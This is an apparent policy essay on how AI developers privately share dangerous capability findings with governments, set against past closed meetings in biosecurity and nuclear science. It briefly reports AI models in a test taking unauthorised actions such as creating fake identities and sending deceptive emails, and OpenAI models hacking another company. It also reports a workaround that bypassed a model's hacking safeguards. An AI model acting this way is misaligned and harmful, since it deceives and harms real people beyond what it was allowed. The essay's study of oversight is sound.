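*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. That debate has mostly been about coordinating a slowdown in AI development, a more drastic step than sharing findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for antitrust permission for rivals to do this. Within days the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek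 exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called Amodei's request "a ruse".

Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could also demand records of private meetings, and company lawyers will presumably consider this when they approve the agenda for the next meeting.

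In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), antitrust experts answered a question about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. They mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but thought that guidance or a business review letter would help. One doubted that safety could justify such an agreement, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. This is a serious obstacle to a coordinated slowdown but much less of one to sharing a capability finding, which does not by itself restrict what anyone develops or sells.

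Another of the experts suggested that a standards body could deal with safety within existing law. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies hope to launch one by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. The companies are basing it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. But a federal regulator supervises FINRA, and courts have relied on that kind of supervision when shielding securities industry self-regulation from antitrust claims. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but dropped it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

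## How do AI companies tell governments in private?

Telling a government about a dangerous finding raises fewer antitrust problems than telling rivals, because officials don't sell competing models. Officials can also do things rivals can't, such as order agencies to secure their computers or summon the heads of banks. But they may also restrict the company's product. Findings reach governments by four main routes: testing agreements, private briefings, the process under Executive Order 14409, and confidential reports that the law requires.

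### Testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. News reports from November 2026 call the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

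By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't interfere with testing. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

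This is probably the most useful route for the company whose model planned hazardous laboratory work. Its own staff may not be able to judge whether the plan would work, or may not be allowed to test it. Government specialists can do more to check it in the two months before release. But the agreements, as NIST describes them, give the government access to the model. NIST mentions "information-sharing" but no duty to hand over what the company's own testers found, so a government team might have to rediscover the laboratory plan, perhaps with less time and less skill at eliciting it.

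The duty of secrecy falls mainly on officials. A federal criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids them to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and classification, where it applies, restricts them further. Much less now reaches the public. In June 2026, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That arrangement could affect who else in the government learns of a finding.

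The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on companies to send it models, but it has been more open about its results. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key safeguards to test their hacking skills. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI disclosed the test and its results within weeks.

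In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Given the timing, the companies may have disliked the publicity, but Washington's growing interest in who sees American models first could explain it equally well.

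### How the Mythos findings spread

The best-documented case of private briefing concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Before the limited release of Mythos on 7 April, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on everything the model could do, for attackers as well as defenders. They included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* attributes this account to an unnamed company official, but Anthropic has also said publicly that it discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. About a week before the release, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke by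 phone with the heads of large technology companies about AI safety, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

Next, on 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of some of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that the meeting was meant to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television.

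Anthropic announced Mythos publicly on the same day, so the meeting gave the banks little or no head start. Anthropic was already giving JPMorgan early access, and JPMorgan's chief executive was the one who couldn't attend. For the other banks, the meeting mostly added emphasis. A bank might have treated the announcement like other alarming news about AI, but it could hardly ignore the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair together.

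The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. By 17 April, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the White House budget office was preparing safeguards so that federal agencies could use it. Amodei went to the White House that day for talks that included the president's chief of staff.

Congress was briefed later. On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to a committee aide cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic met the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to several unnamed sources cited in Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On 13 May, five weeks after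 the announcement, members of the House committee watched a live demonstration behind closed doors. The committee's senior Democrat missed it, as did the chairman and the senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. They could have read a public report later.

Members at the demonstration asked where CISA stood. Anthropic had briefed CISA, a civilian cyber defense agency, before the release, but five weeks later CISA was reportedly still not using the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, reportedly was using it.

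The duty of secrecy varied between meetings. Criminal law protects the secrecy of a classified briefing. The Treasury meeting seems to have relied on the participants' discretion, and people who knew about it were talking to reporters within three days.

It is hard to tell how much the private briefings contributed to the response, since Mythos was also public news from 7 April. The briefings gave some officials earlier notice and a fuller account of the model's offensive uses, and they may have helped to change policy. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after President Trump took office promising to free AI from constraints.

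### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave these improvised contacts a procedure. It applies to one kind of danger only, a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting others, set up a classified process for measuring those capabilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a covered frontier model.
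2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

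Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Partners may get the model weeks before the public does, so officials could see it well before its public release.

Both sides keep some information confidential. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk and nondisclosure. The government keeps its benchmark classified and shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company might therefore hand over its best model and learn that it exceeds the threshold without learning what the threshold is. That would protect the tests from attackers and from developers who might train a model to pass them, but it would also make the result difficult to dispute.

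The order separately called for a clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check any that are found, and prioritize repairs and the distribution of patches. This suits a model like Mythos, which can find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. But the clearinghouse handles software flaws rather than findings about what a model can do. A company that learns its model can break into a power station's computers could send the clearinghouse the flaws the model used. The more important finding, that the model can do this at all, belongs with the NSA's designation process.

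Neither part helps the company with the laboratory plan, because its finding is about biology. Its remaining options are a testing agreement and a briefing.

### What is known about the August framework

Officials presented the voluntary framework to companies at the White House on 4 August, but the administration has not published it. A White House official said that it was complete by the deadline, and almost everything else comes from anonymous sources. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites unnamed sources who listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The details in the right-hand column below come mainly from *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026).

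| Question | Published order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined. Models with downloadable weights are excluded |
| Which version, and when? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release, of versions as close to final as possible |
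| Who reviews it? | The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How do officials protect it? | "Appropriate" security and nondisclosure terms | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developer and government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

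The sources also told Axios that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a remarkable restriction, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own research. The word could just as easily mean government employees, whose access the logs would record.

Axios' sources said that the administration shared a draft of the framework and companies sent back changes, but that nobody could scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting (Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) has the fullest account). A company's lawyers may therefore have to rely on a colleague's memory of the document when they give advice on it. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

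These accounts agree on the main points, though the outlets partly relied on one another and may have shared sources. The preference for near-final models matters most for capability findings. It lets officials test what the public will get, but leaves them at most a few weeks to prepare. By then, the developer will have announced dates and promised customers access. If the company had brought in its laboratory plan at the first alarming result, there would have been time to change the training.

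### What must companies report by law?

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and send certain reports to officials. The laws differ in what they require and how far they have come into force.

| Law | Confidential report | Recipient and deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services: 15 days for incidents, and normally every three months for summaries | An annual report with anonymised, combined data on incidents, starting in 2027 |
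| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual reports from that office |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, and a full report on each model that poses systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office: 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on the harm, and by the time of release for model reports | Summaries of model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

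California exempts these reports from its public records law, although the emergency office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act. EU officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign still have to show some other way that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

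Most of these duties apply only after an incident, and a capability finding usually isn't one. Several of California's categories require death or injury. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless a test was designed to bring out that behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Axios noted that the state laws did not cover the hack. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws, but it can't repeal them.

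The company would not have to report the laboratory plan as an incident in California or New York, because nobody has been harmed and its own testers drew out the plan on purpose. California's emergency office might get a brief mention of it in a quarterly summary if the company thought that using the model internally created a catastrophic risk. At release, the company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment. The EU's code requires the most disclosure, because the model report has to explain the risks the company found and why it considers them acceptable. A signatory could not honestly leave out the laboratory plan, but the AI Office may not learn of it until the day the model goes on sale.

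### The early-warning system proposed in 2024

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, was meant to fill this gap. Discovering a dangerous capability would be enough to prompt a report, even if no incident had occurred. Reports could come from developers, government testers or outside researchers, and some would be mandatory and others voluntary. A coordinator would send each serious report to the agencies and companies able to prepare defences, so warnings about pathogens and warnings about power grids would go to different people. Over time, the government would also learn what the most advanced models can do.

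Parts of this now exist in several places. CAISI is officially the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings together experts from other agencies. The clearinghouse under the executive order most closely resembles O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator, but it handles software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported on plans for an AI-ISAC, which would cover threats to AI security. No single office is clearly in charge. 高 (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce lead the work jointly, and that no one department or official is responsible for dealing with the companies.

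In June 2026 the government received just the kind of warning the proposal was designed for. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to limit its hacking ability. Amazon and five other companies testing it found a workaround that unlocked the model's full abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon alerted the government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence.

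In one sense the warning system worked, because an outside finder saw a problem and officials heard about it quickly. But under the proposal, a coordinator would have weighed the evidence before anyone acted on it. According to an article on the Office of Rep. Liccardo's website, Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's findings were, and Anthropic's technical experts met officials to discuss them. If a coordinator had first settled the dispute, Anthropic might have repaired the safeguard while the model stayed on the market, or the government might have had a stronger case for removing it. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose agreement covers this kind of workaround, but the report to the government decided the outcome.

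### Is the channel voluntary?

The testing agreements are optional on paper, and Executive Order 14409 states that its section on advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Commerce sent Anthropic its letter under separate export control powers ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

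Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, called the move unprecedented. Commerce had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", a phrase the voluntary order also uses, from the restriction on Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls altogether. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

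Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Officials reportedly approved each one. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and made the model generally available on 9 July.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House is running a system of soft compliance. She argued that a developer can't realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block a release. It complied with the June directive but said that such a power should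 come from a transparent process set out in statute.

Reports about the UK institute suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI can decline Britain's requests for models with few consequences, so sharing there is voluntary in practice. In the United States, sharing is legally voluntary, but that doesn't show how free a leading developer is to refuse. Smaller companies may have more freedom to refuse than they want. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the August meeting won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

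A company under this kind of pressure may still have reason to be candid. Suppose it thinks the government is 10% likely to restrict its model if it reports a finding. If it stays quiet, it thinks officials are 40% likely to learn of the finding from someone else and, if they do, 50% likely to restrict the model, perhaps more harshly because the company withheld the finding. Staying quiet therefore carries a 20% risk of restriction (0.4 × 0.5), so the company does better to report. But if outsiders are only 5% likely to discover the finding, that risk falls to 2.5% and the company does better to stay quiet.

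The numbers are invented, but they suggest where the pressure has an effect. Amazon could find the flaw in Fable 5 because the model was available to test. When only the developer has used a model, officials depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to tell them, and the June directive gave every developer a reason to hesitate before sharing findings.

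## What did closed meetings do for biosecurity?

Biologists have argued about how to handle dangerous findings since the 1970s, so they have a longer record with closed meetings than AI companies do. The five well-documented cases range from a conference that kept journalists quiet for less than four days to a repair of DNA screening software that was kept from the public for about fourteen months.

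### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus. The alarm began at a conference in June 1973, where the biochemist Herbert Boyer described new results that his collaborator had reportedly asked him to keep quiet. The audience voted to send a letter alerting the National Academy of Sciences and to publish it. A year later a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and then arranged a meeting at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume them.

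Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the terms of the Asilomar conference. About 150 people came, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and Berg had the final say on the list. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive, and any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, though nobody did. Reporters could use their own recorders to prepare stories but could not broadcast the sound.

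On the last morning, the participants approved a statement that most work could resume under safeguards. Only four or five voted against it. The journalists were free to report it immediately. The next day, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, credits the reporters' presence with increasing public trust. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975, remembers about five years of hearings, angry town meetings and attempts to ban the research in court. Both may be right, since the early coverage was respectful but the public was learning about a decision that scientists had already made. The activist group Science for the People had sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but the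 attendees never formally discussed it.

Reporters could also cover only what the scientists discussed, which did not include biological weapons. In a letter that May (MIT, 1975), David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the US arms control agency that the potential for new weapons was inherent in the technique, but that the conference had been more concerned with the public-health risks of current research. He asked whether the treaty banning biological weapons covered the technique. Berg later defended the omission by saying that weapons, gene therapy and modified crops were "still far in the future". That is hard to reconcile with Baltimore's letter, sent within three months of the conference. The South Seattle Emerald (2025), summarising an article in Nature, adds that the Soviet Union was planning secret work at the time. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and their spokesman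 ended the final session by speaking of an undivided scientific community.

The Asilomar guest list also had gaps in expertise. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. Participants at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could easily become a dangerous germ. Some of the evidence was already available at Asilomar, but the participants there had no time to absorb it, and the NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

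### The bird-flu papers, 2011–12

Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Before *Science* and *Nature* published the results, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review them.

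In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the government to ask for redacted papers that kept the general conclusions but left out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice was not binding. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed to it in principle, provided that the government found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them.

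The World Health Organization (WHO) then held its own meeting in Geneva in February 2012. Twenty-two people read the full and redacted papers under tight security. Scudellari notes in *Experts Debate H5N1 Research* that the WHO kept out journalists and the public but released the list of participants. Keiji Fukuda, who led the meeting, said it was secret because it dealt with the unpublished data that the dispute was about. The WHO had mostly picked people who had some role in the research, had supplied the original viruses or might help carry out a solution.

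The group favoured full publication after a delay, largely because flu laboratories in many countries would need the missing details and no system existed for sending them out confidentially. Some participants also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had cut. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, reportedly disagreed with the rest. CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) quotes Laurie Garrett, a global health specialist, who thought that Fukuda had been wrong to call the resolutions "unanimous". Garrett had not attended the meeting and, like everyone else outside it, had no inside information.

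The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, now with rewritten papers, unpublished data on the spread and evolution of the virus, and a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported publishing Fouchier's, with some scientific clarifications, by 12 votes to 6. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but the minority concluded the opposite.

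The private evidence probably changed less than the rewriting of the papers did. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*, reports Keim's suspicion that the board would have voted no again on the original papers, even with the new evidence. Fouchier said that board members had misunderstood how lethal his virus was. The ferrets that caught it through the air had not died, which the first version of his paper mentioned but did not make clear. Keim also said that a new US policy for overseeing such research, released the day before the board finished, had affected his own view.

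The unpublished data apparently persuaded some members that the findings would help countries watch for dangerous strains. Outsiders could not check this because, at the time, nobody would say what the data showed or who had collected them. Secrecy also prolonged the mistaken belief among the press and public that the airborne virus was as deadly as the natural one. Fouchier did not correct it for months because he felt unable to discuss the details while the journal and the board were reviewing his work.

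Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained to the NIH in a letter that soon leaked. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he thought that officials had planned a "one-sided" meeting, that the technical experts had a stake in the outcome because they did similar research, and that the classified briefing was close to useless. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected all this in a reply covered in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and not commented on it, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She wasn't allowed to discuss its contents. Because the session was closed and the briefing classified, readers of the two letters had little way of telling who was right.

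Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and Science published Fouchier's the following month. The board had meanwhile repeated its call for a secure way to share sensitive results with people with a legitimate need for them. Nobody had built one in time, so the choice in 2012 was between publishing everything and giving the details to almost no one.

### The Harvard genome meeting, 2016

The meeting at Harvard on 10 May 2016 was more about a project than a finding. About 150 invited scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs discussed whether to build an entire human genome from chemicals within ten years. The genome would be built in a cell line, and the plan did not involve making people. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who helped organise the meeting, described the aim as moving from reading genetic material to writing it (*Secret Harvard meeting on synthetic human genomes incites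 ethics debate*, a Washington Post report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society).

In the invitation, the organisers told participants not to bring journalists or tweet about the day. Church said this was because the organisers had submitted an article about the project to a journal and were not supposed to discuss the idea in public before it came out.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, was invited but chose not to attend. The day before the meeting, he posted the restrictions on Twitter and wrote that anyone who needed secrecy to discuss such research was "doing something wrong", according to Boston Magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis*. He then published an essay with Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at Northwestern University.

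Endy and Zoloth (2016), in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?*, objected to the order of events as much as to the closed meeting. They wanted an open discussion of whether the project was morally right before anyone planned how to do it. They argued that most of the people first involved had a material interest in going ahead, and that theologians, philosophers and longstanding critics of the field should have been included from the start. They also worried that controversy could hurt unrelated research. After another team made polio virus from scratch in 2002, the controversy led to cancelled public funding for DNA synthesis, which set back other work. Endy and Zoloth thought that synthesizing less controversial genomes would be more useful and would advance the technology just as well.

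Endy had co-founded a company that builds DNA and might have profited from a project that created demand for it, so his objection is harder to dismiss as fear of biology. The Center for Genetics and Society, which is often critical of biotechnology, went further in *Behind Closed Doors*, calling the meeting "a new low in scientific accountability".

Science published the organisers' proposal on 2 June, about three weeks after the meeting. By then, much of the discussion about the meeting was about its secrecy. The organisers had apparently kept it confidential to protect a publication, and no dangerous recipe was shared there that could have justified the secrecy to outsiders.

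### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists think doing so would take at least another decade, but some of them had been working towards it for years.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect a mirror cell. Immunologists told her that it might not. Many immunologists, ecologists and biosafety experts had never worried about mirror cells because they thought the cells were science fiction. Each side therefore knew something that would have alarmed the other. Their informal conversations grew into a working group during 2023 and 2024.

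In December 2024 the group went public with an article in Science and a technical report of about 300 pages. There were 38 authors in nine countries, including specialists in immunology, plant disease, ecology and biosecurity, according to a press release from JCVI, a genomics research institute. They warned that mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants with little defence against them, and called for a broad public conversation. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some members of the group were warning against a technology they had spent years trying to build.

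The private stage allowed specialists to test an alarming idea before announcing it. If the immunologists had found a good reason not to worry, there would have been no public scare. The delay also did little harm, since no one could build the organism in the meantime. The group then published enough for critics to challenge its reasoning, something the H5N1 board could not do because its data were confidential.

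Since then the discussion has mostly been open. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported that Adamala joined hundreds of scientists at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting. Other researchers have met in Manchester and Singapore to examine the evidence. Some of the scientists helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports this work, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The size of the danger is still in dispute, as that title suggests.

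### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences that resemble known threats. AI tools for designing proteins can propose altered versions of those threats that look different but might still work.

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested DNA companies' screening while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington in October 2023. They worked with David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for protein design. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent AI-altered sequences for the toxin ricin to four companies and that virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the White House National Security Council, came to the workshop with their paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

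Closed meetings brought the problem to the people who could fix it, much like embargoed disclosure of a software flaw. Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that the team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test the screening methods and develop patches. The full test used more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team first described the tests and patches publicly in a December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. After the companies had deployed the updated software, the team published its results in Science in October 2025 (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*).

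Donlon reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. That is a large improvement on the first test, when almost everything got through, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The first test covered versions of a single toxin, while the 97% refers to the sequences judged most dangerous in a much larger set. All of the sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. The remaining 3% could still be a problem, because an AI tool can easily generate new variants. The patch also has no effect at companies that don't screen their orders.

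The Science article left out the more hazardous data and code, which are controlled by a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS divides them into tiers by risk, and researchers who want access have to explain who they are and what they plan to do. This tiered access is roughly what the NSABB had asked for in 2012. IBBIS had an easier job than the WHO would have had, because the companies had already installed the fix and few people urgently needed the restricted files, whereas flu laboratories across the world might have needed the H5N1 details straight away.

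This case also suggests that AI companies may be able to partly patch a dangerous biological capability, even if they can't remove the knowledge from the model. If a model produces a hazardous laboratory plan that depends on buying a particular piece of DNA, the company could help block that step by confidentially warning the firms that sell DNA.

### Does an end date make secrecy acceptable?

The five cases only partly support the idea that people accept a closed meeting if it has a clear end and leads to something public, and resent it otherwise.

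| Case | Who took part? | What did they keep private? | When did that end? | What did the public get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | About 150 participants, plus 16 journalists | News of the discussions | At the close of the conference | Press reports and a published statement |
| H5N1 | 22 people at the WHO meeting, 18 voting members of the US board | The full papers, new data and a classified briefing | On publication for the papers, with no set date for the rest | Both papers |
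| Harvard | About 150 scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs | The discussion and a forthcoming article | When the article came out, three weeks later | A proposal in Science |
| Mirror life | A working group that grew to 38 authors | Early discussions and drafts | When the group finished its analysis | An article and a technical report |
| AI-designed proteins | Microsoft, outside researchers and DNA companies | The weakness and how to exploit it | After the patch, except for the riskiest data | A preprint and an article, with the rest available on application |

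Only Asilomar gave outsiders a definite end date in advance, and it still faced years of protest. The secrecy around the Harvard meeting was brief and ended in a publication, yet it probably caused the most resentment of the five. The mirror-life and protein groups worked privately for much longer and seem to have drawn little criticism for it.

The reason for the secrecy explains more than how long it lasted. It is easy to see why researchers would hide a flaw in DNA screening until it is fixed. A journal's publication rules are a much weaker reason to keep the public out of a discussion about the human genome. Secrecy is also easier to accept when participants are reporting bad news about their own field. The mirror-life scientists were arguing against work that some of them had wanted to do, while the Harvard group was planning a project that many of its members hoped to join. The H5N1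 meetings fall between these two cases because the hazard was real but several of the experts had an interest in publication. The Asilomar scientists were praised for accepting limits on their own research, but much of the criticism they received was for writing those limits themselves.

These five famous cases are not a representative sample. People may also forgive secrecy more easily when they like the result. More seriously, all five became well known because something reached the public, so each was bound to have a public product. If a closed group of biologists decided against publishing a warning, or fixed a problem and told nobody, there would be no article in Science to find it by. The cases can show that private work sometimes leads to a repair or a well-tested warning, but they can't show how often it does.

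## What did secrecy and private dialogue do in the nuclear field?

Historians can read the private letters of the physicists who studied uranium in 1939 and 1940, so they know which results those physicists withheld and who had to work without them. Nobody can yet trace withheld results this way in recent biology.

People cite several nuclear precedents for AI. Wartime physicists used secrecy to try to keep knowledge from an enemy. American power companies have inspected one another's reactors in private since the early 1980s, and scientists from rival states met behind closed doors throughout the Cold War. Both groups wanted knowledge to reach people who might not otherwise hear it or believe it.

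### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–42

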